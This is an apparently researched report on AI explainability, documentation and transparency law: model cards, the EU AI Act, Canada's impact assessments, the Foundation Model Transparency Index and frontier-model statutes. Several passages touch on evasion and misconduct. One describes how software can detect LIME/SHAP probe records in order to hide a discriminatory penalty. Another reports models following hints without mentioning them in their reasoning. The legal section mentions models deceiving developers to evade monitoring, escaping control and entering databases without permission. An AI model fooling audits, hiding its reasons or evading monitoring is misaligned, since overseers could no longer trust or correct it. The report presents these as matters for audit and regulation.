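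Different methods can also give conflicting explanations of the same decision. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work, and 21 said they had often encountered such conflicts. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. They also compared six methods on four datasets and found that the explanations often conflicted. One measure of agreement was the share of top-ranked inputs that two explanations had in common, so two lists of five inputs with three in common would score 0.6.

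In a separate survey of 24 data scientists, 86% of responses described either following an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favourite method, or not knowing what to do. The samples are small, but they suggest that even specialists have no established way to decide which explanation to believe. Some of the conflicts are harmless because the methods measure different things. A conflict over whether bankruptcy helped or hurt is much more serious for someone who has to act on the answer.

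*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree more. This would make the explanations less confusing, but two methods that agree can both be misleading.

A dishonest lender can also hide a forbidden factor from an explanation by choosing whom to compare the applicant with. Suppose the formula secretly subtracts 10 points from anyone born abroad, and the applicant was born abroad. If the lender compares her with another applicant born abroad, attribution gives her birthplace a contribution of zero, because both applicants lose the same 10 points.

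The lender could also adapt the model to deceive the explanation method. Krishna and colleagues cite work by Slack and others showing that LIME and SHAP are vulnerable to such attacks. Both methods test a model on artificial records, some of which don't resemble real people, such as an applicant with 1.4 missed payments. Software could detect these records and apply the birthplace penalty only to real applicants, making birthplace seem irrelevant in the explanation. An inspector should therefore not rely on the lender's explanations, and could detect the penalty by submitting pairs of realistic records that differ only in birthplace.

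### The argument for readable models

Rudin argues that organisations should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. She starts from the idea that an explanation of an opaque model is a second, simpler model. If it matched the original perfectly, nobody would need the original. If it matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and a person reading it cannot tell which kind of case theirs is.

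Even an explanation that predicts the model's output well can name the wrong factors. Rudin argues that ProPublica, the news organisation that accused COMPAS of racial bias, made this mistake. ProPublica fitted its own simple model to the COMPAS scores and found that race still mattered after accounting for age and criminal history. According to Rudin, this didn't show that COMPAS used race, because COMPAS appears to combine age and criminal history in a more complicated way than ProPublica's model allowed. The dispute was hard to settle because the workings of COMPAS were secret.

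Complexity also causes practical mistakes. If clerks have a 1% chance of entering each of 130 factors wrongly, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. Judges may also not know which facts a score already includes. COMPAS scores don't include the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to account for it separately, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't realise this.

Rudin disputes the usual defence of opaque models, that they are more accurate. She calls a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for data in which each column has a clear meaning, such as income or age. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Interpretable results helped the team find mistakes in the data, and correcting these improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did.

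There are good replies to parts of this argument. The claim that explanations must be wrong applies to methods that replace the model with a simpler one, but not to a counterfactual that someone has checked by running the original model. "With an income of €62,500, the system would have approved you" can be exactly true of a model that nobody understands, although it describes only a small part of the model's behaviour. Rudin accepts that some high-stakes uses might need an opaque model, but reports never having come across one. Images and free text are harder cases for the argument, since their raw data have no columns with obvious meanings.

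For credit, benefits and similar decisions based on tabular data, the argument for interpretable models is strong enough to put the burden of proof on the deployer. A lender that wants to use an opaque model should have to show that it tried an interpretable one and that the gain in accuracy is large enough to matter. Commercial incentives work against this, because a company that sells predictions may struggle to charge for three rules that anyone can copy.

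### The reasons language models give

A large language model seems easy to explain because it can write out reasons for its answers in ordinary prose. Many models produce step-by-step reasoning, called a "chain of thought", before they answer. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it reflects what actually determined the answer.

One common test adds a hint to a question, such as a remark that the user believes the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint influenced it, and faithful reasoning should mention the hint. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises experiments from 2023 and 2025 in which models often followed hints without mentioning them. It also cites a 2026 finding that reasoning can be "performative", meaning that a model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer.

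A model's written reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to get the answer right. This makes sense because a model partly relies on the written steps to do a hard calculation, but it can answer an easy question without them and still write a justification. Refusing a loan may be more like answering the easy question, since a model could produce a plausible decision from the applicant's file without written reasoning.

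Models trained to reason at length seem to give more faithful explanations. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study in which three such models, QwQ-32b, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, were substantially more faithful than comparable models without that training. But the study used only hints about the user's opinion, on a single multiple-choice benchmark, and all three models are from an earlier generation. *Lie to Me* also cites evidence that models can appear faithful while leaving out key factors.

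A more direct test changes the factors listed as decisive in the model's explanation. *Position* (2026), a paper on making language models consistent with their own statements, treats reasoning as faithful if the model's behaviour on the altered case matches what the reasoning implies. Suppose a language model refuses the loan applicant and gives the missed payment as the decisive reason. The lender can remove the payment from the file and run the model again. If the model still refuses, the stated reason was wrong or incomplete. If it approves, the reason has passed one test. The applicant's name might also have affected the decision, and the lender would have to vary that separately.

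The paper suggests using such tests to train models as well as to evaluate them. A lender should test a model's explanations before presenting them to applicants as the reasons for a decision, however convincing they sound.

### What people understand from explanations

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports the best-known early experiments on readable models, four studies with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model used either two inputs or eight, and participants saw either its formula or only its predictions. The first experiment randomly assigned 1,250 people to one of these four versions or to a group without a model. The four versions made the same predictions for almost every apartment, so any differences in behaviour between them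 came from the presentation.

People who saw the two-input formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. They did not follow its predictions more closely than other participants did, though doing so would have made their estimates more accurate. Seeing a formula also made people worse at correcting the model's mistakes. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overvalued an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Participants who could see the $350,000 figure stayed closer to the inflated price than those who could not.

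A second experiment with 750 people gave similar results. In the fourth experiment, the researchers pointed out which apartments were unusual, and the difference almost disappeared. They think the formula had overloaded people with information and distracted them from the odd number of bathrooms. These results weaken the assumption that people using a readable model will notice its mistakes. They are weaker evidence against the argument that specialists can find faults in such a model, because the participants were laypeople who had only just encountered it.

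A more recent experiment, *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026), tested whether people recognise the limits of an explanation. The 316 participants saw explanations of an AI model's decisions on credit card limits, some as SHAP attributions and others as curves showing how the score would change as one input varied. Each person answered ten questions about two new applicants. The explanation contained the answers to only four of the questions, and the right response to the other six was "cannot tell from this explanation".

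Some participants had first practised with a chatbot. One version explained why the explanation on the screen could not answer a question, and a fuller version also provided another explanation that could. Nobody could use the chatbot during the test.

| Preparation | Unanswerable questions recognised, SHAP | Unanswerable questions recognised, curves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
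| Chatbot that explained the limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot that also gave a suitable explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

With SHAP alone, people answered 67.6% of the answerable questions correctly, so they could generally understand the explanations. Their main difficulty was drawing conclusions that the explanations didn't support. With the fuller chatbot, people answered 80.4% of the answerable questions correctly, which suggests that they had not simply learned to choose "cannot tell" more often.

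In earlier interviews with nine people, several treated an attribution as advice about what to change. The invented lender's applicant could easily make the same mistake. If she learned that her income contributed +8, she might decide that earning more was pointless, even though an income of €62,500 would get her the loan. Seeing several explanations side by side did not reliably help the interviewees either. They often settled on one they found intuitive and relied on it for questions it could not answer.

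The form of a counterfactual may matter too. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, asked 236 people to estimate house prices with an AI model's help. One group got no explanation, and the others got attributions, counterfactuals with single values, or counterfactuals with ranges of values. Only the group with ranges estimated prices significantly better than the group without explanations. That group also relied on the AI more often, but not when the researchers hid three of the ten facts about a house.

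Röber and colleagues conclude that ranges are better, but the differences between the types of explanation were not statistically significant. No type helped people predict the AI's output for a new house. Ranges are still a sensible choice for the loan applicant, since "any income above €62,500" is more useful to her than a single figure, provided the lender has checked that the whole range holds true.

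### Whether explanations improve decisions

Caseworkers and loan officers also receive explanations, usually to help them decide when to follow a system's advice. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies of tasks with right and wrong answers. People given AI advice and an explanation performed 0.52 standard deviations better than people working alone. Most of this benefit came from the advice, since adding an explanation to it improved performance by only 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16).

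An effect of 0.09 is very small. If results follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with an explanation would outperform one without it about 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% if explanations had no effect. The estimate may also be too high. The effect was 0.28 in the studies with the greatest risk of bias but only 0.05, and not statistically significant, in the most reliable ones. The type of explanation made no significant difference.

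Explanations may help more in some conditions than the averages suggest. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed 74 studies of people working with AI. They measured whether the person and the AI together outperformed the better of the two alone, a harder test than Haag's.

When people got explanations but no feedback on the right answers, the combination did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two. When they got both explanations and feedback, it did 0.30 better, although the 95% interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. One plausible reason is that feedback lets people learn when the AI is reliable. But only 10 of the 74 studies included feedback, and none varied it experimentally, so other differences between the studies could explain the result.

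If people need feedback to benefit from explanations, explanations are poorly suited to many real decisions, where feedback is late or missing. A loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid. A deployer could help by showing staff how past cases turned out or which decisions were later corrected.

People can also rely on AI more for the wrong reasons. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) cites a stock-trading experiment in which people followed a confident AI's wrong advice more often when the explanation gave similar examples than when it listed important factors or rules. Across 90 studies, Atf and Lewis (2025) found that explanations are associated with greater trust (*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*). But more trust makes decisions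 worse when the advice is bad.

### From an explanation to a successful appeal

The experiments measured understanding, accuracy and reliance, but people affected by a wrong decision may care more about getting it reversed. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) examines how far counterfactuals help them do so, and notes the criticism that explanations of algorithms can miss the factors that determined the outcome.

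Freiesleben and colleagues argue that common explanations are weak grounds for an appeal even when they reveal something odd. Suppose LIME shows that asking for a larger loan would have improved someone's chances. This suggests that the model is wrong about some applicants with similar records, but most models are wrong about someone, and the decision about this applicant could still be correct. They propose three stronger kinds of evidence:

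- **Wrong data.** If the missed payment belongs to another person with the same name, the applicant's correct score is 60 and the lender's own rule requires approval.
- **Missing facts.** She might show that she has paid her rent on time for ten years, which the formula ignores.
- **Disagreement between equally good models.** Developers make arbitrary choices when they train a model, and different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people.

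The last kind of evidence is disagreement among equally good models. Suppose the lender replaces its formula with machine learning and trains 100 equally good models, of which 40 would approve the applicant and 60 would refuse her. If approval is correct, 60 models are wrong about her, and if refusal is correct, 40 are, so a model chosen at random has at least a 40% chance of being wrong. Some applicants will always be near the cut-off, and the lender has to decide somehow, but a chance of error that high is a good reason to have a person look at the file.

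Direct evidence about appeals comes only from real disputes, such as the 168 that Stewart collected. The main obstacle was lack of access to evidence in about three-quarters of them, and not knowing the reason for the decision in only 7%. The 7% figure may be too low, since people who don't know why they were refused may never bring a case. Precise but unusable explanations, such as "your score was 42" with no pass mark or factors, helped people about as little as no explanation.

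In one of the successful cases, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission obtained a $365,000 settlement in 2023 from iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company whose hiring software had filtered out older applicants. The commission could show this from the results for many applicants, so it did not need to explain any individual decision.

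## Documentation by developers and deployers

Documentation is supposed to record results like those that exposed iTutorGroup's hiring software, which an explanation of one rejection would not have contained. It is meant to do so before anyone complains, and to include the facts about data, design and purpose that outsiders need to interpret the results. Developers and deployers write most of this documentation. They know their systems best, but they also have a reason to make them look good.

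### Six documents and their readers

In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet. They took the idea from electronics, where manufacturers supply a sheet listing each component's operating limits. The dataset's creator answers questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and labelled the data, which uses suit it and who will maintain it.

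Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card a year later. *MetaGAI* (2026) describes it as a structured summary of a trained model's intended use, evaluation settings, performance and limitations. Mitchell and colleagues also wanted developers to report results separately for different groups of people, because an average can hide a failure that affects only some groups.

A product usually contains more than a model. A chatbot may combine a language model with content filters, a search tool and standing instructions from the developer. A system card describes the whole product. AI companies now use the term for the long reports on capabilities, risks and safeguards that they publish with major releases.

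The other three documents mostly serve legal purposes. A provider compiles a technical file to show regulators that its system complies with the law, and writes instructions so that deployers can use the system properly. An impact assessment, usually written before deployment, analyses whom a system may harm and how the organisation will prevent that harm.

| Document | Who writes it | Main fields | Who reads it | Who checks it |
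|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Creator of the dataset | Purpose, contents, collection, labelling, suitable uses, maintenance | Developers choosing data | Usually nobody |
| Model card | Developer of the model | Intended use, test data, results by group, limits | Developers and deployers choosing a model | Usually nobody, though outsiders with access can repeat the tests |
| System card | Developer of the product | Capabilities, risks, safeguards, test results | Customers, researchers, the press | Sometimes outside evaluators whom the developer invites |
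| Technical file | Provider | Design, data, tests, risk management | Regulators | The provider, then a regulator if it asks |
| Instructions for use | Provider | Purpose, accuracy, known risks, human oversight | Deployers | A regulator if it asks |
| Impact assessment | Usually the deployer | People affected, possible harms, safeguards, complaints | Managers, regulators, sometimes the public | Varies; in Canada, sometimes peer reviewers |

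Each document depends on the ones before it. Suppose a company builds a hiring tool from old job applications, and the datasheet records that very few applicants had taken a career break of more than a year. If the company leaves this out of the model card and the instructions, a hospital that wants to recruit returning nurses has no reason to test the tool on them. Its impact assessment will then miss the problem, even if the hospital writes it carefully.

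### A model card for a hiring tool

The card below is for an invented tool, CV Ranker, that recommends applicants for interview.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version and provider | CV Ranker 2.1, Example Recruitment Ltd, March 2026 |
| Intended use | Recommending applicants for customer-service jobs; a recruiter decides whom to interview |
| Uses to avoid | Other occupations; rejecting anyone without human review |
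| Training data | 60,000 applications to four retailers, 2018–2024, with the recruiters' decisions |
| Test data | 2,000 later applications. Two recruiters judged each applicant without seeing the tool's recommendation |
| Overall accuracy | 86% |
| Known limits | Few applicants with long career breaks; no results by disability or ethnicity, because the retailers did not collect this information |

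The results by group complete the card:

| Test result | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qualified applicants | 400 | 400 |
| Qualified but not recommended | 80 (20%) | 48 (12%) |
| Unqualified applicants | 600 | 600 |
| Unqualified but recommended | 60 (10%) | 90 (15%) |
| Correct recommendations overall | 86.0% | 86.2% |

The tool is almost equally accurate for women and men, but it makes different mistakes about them. It misses one in five qualified women and about one in eight qualified men, and it passes unqualified men more often than unqualified women. A card that reported only the accuracy for each sex would make the tool seem to treat them alike. The gap of 8 percentage points in miss rates is unlikely to be an accident of the sample, since its 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 13 points.

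A retailer that reads this card could have a recruiter look again at applicants the tool did not recommend, or buy a different tool. A regulator would want the underlying test records, and would probably question the word "qualified", which means only that two recruiters judged an applicant to be qualified. If recruiters undervalue women's experience, the true gap could be wider. A rejected applicant would learn that such mistakes are common, but not whether the tool had made one in her case.

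### What developers leave out of model cards

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models in January 2026 on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and found model cards for 498 of them. The cards varied widely in quality and structure.

The gaps tend to be in the fields that matter most to the people a model may harm. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) graded 100 cards from the site. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing needs. Only about 60% named unsuitable uses, and about 20% mentioned interpretability. An earlier analysis of some 32,000 cards by Liang and colleagues also found that the sections on evaluation and limitations were often missing or incomplete.

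When developers do discuss ethics, they focus on a few subjects. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) cites an analysis of 256 model cards in which the most common themes were risks in the model's behaviour, intended uses and ways to reduce risk.

*Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) compared the cards of 500 models with the models' measured performance and found only a weak positive correlation between a card's completeness and performance. It also compared the scores developers had reported with scores from its own tests. The weak correlation gives deployers a reason to read a card's contents rather than rely on its length. Cards are still useful, because buyers need complete and honest information even when the model is poor.

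All these figures come from openly shared models, many of them built by volunteers or small research groups. They don't show how often companies that sell hiring or credit tools publish a card.

### Technical files and instructions under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act makes several of these voluntary documents mandatory. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk system, so CV Ranker's provider would have to comply if it sold the tool in the EU after the high-risk rules take effect in December 2027.

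Article 11 requires the provider to prepare a technical file before it puts the system on the market, and to keep the file up to date. Annex IV lists the contents:

- a general description of the system, its purpose and its versions
- the design choices, the system's general logic and the computing resources used in development
- datasheets covering the origin, selection, labelling and cleaning of the training data
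- test procedures and results, with dated and signed test reports
- accuracy for the specific groups on whom the provider intends deployers to use the system, and foreseeable unintended outcomes
- the risk management system, human oversight measures and the plan for monitoring the system after its sale

Small companies may use a simplified form. The provider keeps the file for ten years and gives it to a national authority on reasoned request, but does not publish it. For hiring tools, the provider also checks its own compliance, so an outsider might not read the file until something has gone wrong.

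Article 13 requires the system to come with instructions that state its intended purpose, its accuracy, when it may create risks, how to interpret its output and what human oversight it needs. Where appropriate, the instructions must also give its performance for specific groups. CV Ranker's provider would therefore have to consider passing its figures on women and men to the retailers who buy the tool. The retailers must follow the instructions but have no general duty to show them to applicants.

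The phrase "where appropriate" is a weakness because a provider could decide that results by group are unnecessary when overall accuracy is nearly equal across groups. CV Ranker's figures show that this inference is wrong. Technical standards could remove the provider's discretion by naming the error rates that every hiring tool must report.

### Impact assessments and Canada's questionnaire

A provider cannot foresee every setting in which organisations will use its system, so some laws also require an assessment from the deployer. Article 27 of the AI Act requires one from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of certain credit-scoring and insurance systems. Before first using the system, they must describe how and how often they will use it, which groups it may affect, what harm it could do, who will oversee it and how people can complain. They then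 notify the national authority of the results. A city council that used CV Ranker would have to complete this assessment, but an ordinary retailer would not.

Canada has required something similar of federal departments since 2020. Its Algorithmic Impact Assessment is an online questionnaire that the department itself completes, with 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it. The risk questions cover, for example, whether the system affects access to rights or services and whether it relies on sensitive personal data. Each answer carries points, and the system's risk score as a percentage of the maximum determines its impact level.

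| Impact level | Share of the maximum score | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate |
| III | 51–75% | High |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high |

If a department earns at least 80% of the available points for reducing risk, the tool deducts 15% from the system's risk score. A system at 54% of the maximum would be at level III, but the deduction lowers its score to 45.9% and puts it at level II. Higher levels carry more duties. At levels III and IV, for example, a human must make the final decision. A department can lighten its duties by answering yes to enough questions about safeguards, so it is important that somebody checks those answers. The department must publish the completed assessment.

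### What visa applicants could learn from a published assessment

Canada's immigration department uses an algorithm to sort applications for temporary resident visas, which cover tourists and family visitors among others. In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) compared the department's published assessment of this system with what applicants wrote about their experiences.

The assessment puts the system at level II. According to the assessment, the system sorts applications by complexity and can automatically find routine applicants eligible, but only officers refuse applications. Officers do not see the system's rules or analysis, to keep the system from influencing them. The department also published a peer review by Canada's National Research Council. The reviewers identified the model as a decision tree, a branching series of questions, and praised its transparency.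 They recommended also trying more complex models, but the department kept the decision tree because it was easier to explain.

Readers can learn a good deal from these two documents about how the department governs the system, but much less about how the system handles an application. The assessment gives little detail on which facts the model uses, how it defines the tiers or how sorting affects waiting times. Only nine of the 65 risk questions call for a written explanation. The assessment mentions bias tests and audit trails, but repeatedly notes that the supporting material is not public.

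To learn what applicants understood, Das and colleagues collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums on Canadian immigration. They used software to group the posts by subject, then closely read the three groups specific to temporary visas, about 5% of the total. Applicants discussed how much money they needed to show, whether a US visa would speed things up and whether to apply with their families. One post asked whether C$1,500 was enough for a traveller with a four-hour stopover in Canada, who had declared that amount and been told that his finances were insufficient.

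Waiting was the other main concern. Applicants compared official processing times with their own, and in one exchange they reported that the estimate had grown from about 210 days to more than 390. Some had a job offer with a deadline, or wanted a parent to be present at a birth. The department had rated the system's effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", partly because the system never refuses anyone. But sorting can delay those it does not favour, and the questionnaire gives delay little weight as a harm.

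Das and colleagues conclude that the system is open to auditors but not understandable to applicants. The evidence only partly supports this. Reddit users are not a representative sample, and nobody asked them whether they had read the assessment. Many of their questions were also about refusals, which officers decided without seeing the algorithm's analysis. The traveller needed the officer to explain properly why C$1,500 was too little, which a better assessment would not have done.

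The criticism about waiting times is stronger, because the assessment was the right place to address them. The department could publish the average wait in each tier and the share of each nationality that the system sends to the slower tiers. This would help the public judge the policy without revealing how to get into the faster tier.

### General-purpose models and their training data

A company that builds a hiring tool on a large language model depends on documentation from that model's developer. Under Article 53 of the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models have had four duties since August 2025:

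1. They must keep technical documentation on the model's design, training, testing and energy use, and give it to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request.
2. They must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits.
3. They must adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
4. They must publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content they used for training.

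Only the last document has to be public. The Commission's template for it covers the provider and the model, the sources of data, and how the provider processed the data. The provider must name the large public datasets it used and say whether it used licensed data, personal user data or synthetic data. It must also list the top 10% of the internet domains it collected material from, ranked by the amount of content taken, with a shorter list for small companies.

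A newspaper could learn from such a list that a developer had copied large amounts from its website, but not which articles. The owner of a small blog outside the top 10% could not learn from it whether the developer had copied anything. The template is a compromise between copyright holders, who wanted to identify individual works, and developers, who regard the composition of their data as a trade secret. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

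The Act exempts most open-source models from the first two duties, but not from the copyright policy or the public summary. Companies can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The Code includes a standard documentation form that marks each field as intended for the AI Office, national authorities or companies building on the model.

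### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The best evidence on how much the developers of these models disclose comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other American universities ("foundation model" is another name for a general-purpose model). The researchers choose 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company discloses the energy it used for training, and give the company one point for each indicator its disclosures satisfy. They let the company respond before finalizing its score.

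Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, give the results of all three rounds:

| Round | Companies | Source of the information | Indicators | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Researchers collected public material | Original 100 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Companies submitted reports | Original 100 | 58 | 85 |
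| December 2025 | 13 | Companies submitted seven reports; researchers compiled six | Revised 100 | 41 | 95 |

The averages rose and then fell sharply, but they are not directly comparable because the method changed each time. In 2024 companies could include previously unpublished information in their reports, and they did so for an average of 16.6 indicators each. This information became public only because the researchers had asked for it.

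In 2025 the researchers rewrote the indicators. For example, they replaced two indicators that gave credit for defining and describing a model's capabilities with a single, more specific one about which capabilities the developer had deliberately trained for in the last stage of development. A company whose disclosures stayed the same could have earned two points for them in 2024 and none in 2025. The set of companies also changed, with Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI included for the first time.

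Some companies became more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024, but not for the model assessed in 2025. Meta's transparency score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37, though the new indicators may explain part of both drops, and Mistral's may also be partly due to its not preparing its own report. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), the researchers had to prepare the reports for Mistral, Anthropic, xAI, Midjourney, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

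Comparisons within the 2025 round are safer. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that these two shared nothing about their training data, their models' risks or the steps they took to reduce them. Companies were generally most secretive about training data, computing power, how people use their models and the effects of that use. Most published many test results, but none adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests. Such overlap can inflate a model's score because the model has already seen some of the questions.

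IBM's score is evidence that a company can disclose far more than most do and stay in business, though IBM sells mainly to other businesses, which may demand more information than consumers do. Wan and colleagues also found that companies scored considerably higher if they wrote their own reports and engaged with the researchers, so the index partly measures how much effort companies put into answering it. It also gives no credit for good conduct, so a company could score well by openly describing poor practices.

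### Laws for the most capable models

Legislators in California and New York have written separate rules for "frontier" models, the most capable ones, to address catastrophic risks rather than unfair decisions about individuals. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a model carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control. This definition excludes discrimination by a language model against job applicants, even if it affects a million people.

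New York's RAISE Act originally differed more from California's SB 53 than it does now. According to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul thought the bill imposed broad duties without enough detail, and she agreed with legislators to bring it closer to the California law. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley. The amended text is in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*.

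The EU's AI Act adds duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and the safety chapter of the Code of Practice offers a way to meet them.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations creates a presumption of systemic risk |
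| Published | Safety framework; report on each new model | Safety framework; report on each new model | Summary of training data; summaries of the safety framework and model report where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| For authorities only | Risks from internal use; incident reports | Risks from internal use; incident reports | Full safety framework and model report; technical documentation; incident reports |
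| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Position in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties in force since August 2025; Commission can impose fines since August 2026 |

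Both state laws place their main duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers' frameworks must explain how they judge whether a model is dangerous, what they do in response, how they use outside assessors and how they protect unreleased models from theft. With each new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results. They can meet this requirement by including the summaries in a system card, which is otherwise voluntary. Smaller frontier developers need only publish basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions.

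Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Outsiders have no other reliable way to learn about those models, since a company may use one for months before releasing it, or never release it. In California the summaries and incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, and in New York to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Both laws exempt these documents from public records requests. The public will get annual reports with anonymised totals, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York.

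Few incidents will qualify for a report under the two state laws. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring counts only if this happens outside a test and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The EU Code is broader, covering serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of the weights, even if no one is injured. It gives developers five days to report them. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) note that models have already exploited unknown software flaws and entered outside databases without permission. They say California still needs to ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

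The threshold of 10²⁶ operations may also exclude important models. Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less computing power than that, including some that advanced the frontier of capabilities. An Anthropic employee clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, which the state laws also count, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. If so, neither law would require a report on those models, although Anthropic could still publish one. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and should cover more of them. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definition, but only the legislature can change it.

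Illinois has passed a similar law, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports. The federal government has resisted such laws. In December 2025, an executive order by President Trump directed agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). SB 53 itself does not apply where federal law overrides it.

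The Code's main weakness is that it is voluntary. In 2025 Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Companies that don't sign must still obey the EU's AI Act and demonstrate compliance in some other way.

### Keeping documentation from becoming a formality

Critics object that an organisation documenting its own system will fill in the form but leave out whatever might embarrass it. Model cards lend this some support. Nearly every popular model on Hugging Face has one, but many lack the section on limitations. *MetaGAI* and *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* both concern software that writes model cards. Such software can save developers time, but it can also produce a plausible paragraph on fairness for a model that nobody has tested for fairness.

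One proposed remedy is a standard set of fields, which makes omissions visible and lets readers compare systems, but its success depends on which fields are included. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) examined about 97,500 machine-readable records for models on Hugging Face. The records had every field that the format required, which is unsurprising because software generated them, but they often lacked information specific to AI, such as datasets, limitations and safety risks.

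A useful form would require numbers and state what they must measure. If a form for hiring tools has a field for "fairness", CV Ranker's provider can write that the tool is equally accurate for women and men. If the field is "share of qualified applicants not recommended, by sex, with the number tested", the provider has to enter 20% and 12%. The form should also include "not measured" as an explicit answer, as in the card's entry on disability, so that readers don't mistake a blank for a good result.

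Reported numbers can still be wrong, which is why outsiders need to verify them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, for instance, includes a plan to give independent evaluators access comparable to that of the company's own risk assessors, though a company that invites evaluators can usually also end their access.

Legislators have added penalties for false statements. SB 53 and the RAISE Act forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. Large developers can also be fined for breaking their own published frameworks. Under the AI Act, a company that gives authorities incorrect or misleading information about a high-risk system risks a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide turnover. California's maximum fine of $1 million is 0.01% of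 annual revenue for a developer that takes in $10 billion a year, so publicity may be a stronger deterrent than the fine.

Penalizing only false statements encourages vagueness, because a company can break a promise to test every model for 30 days but can hardly break a promise of "appropriate testing." New York's law goes slightly further than California's by requiring developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject. Regulators will have to decide how much detail is enough, a question that Singer and colleagues also count among the choices that will shape California's law.

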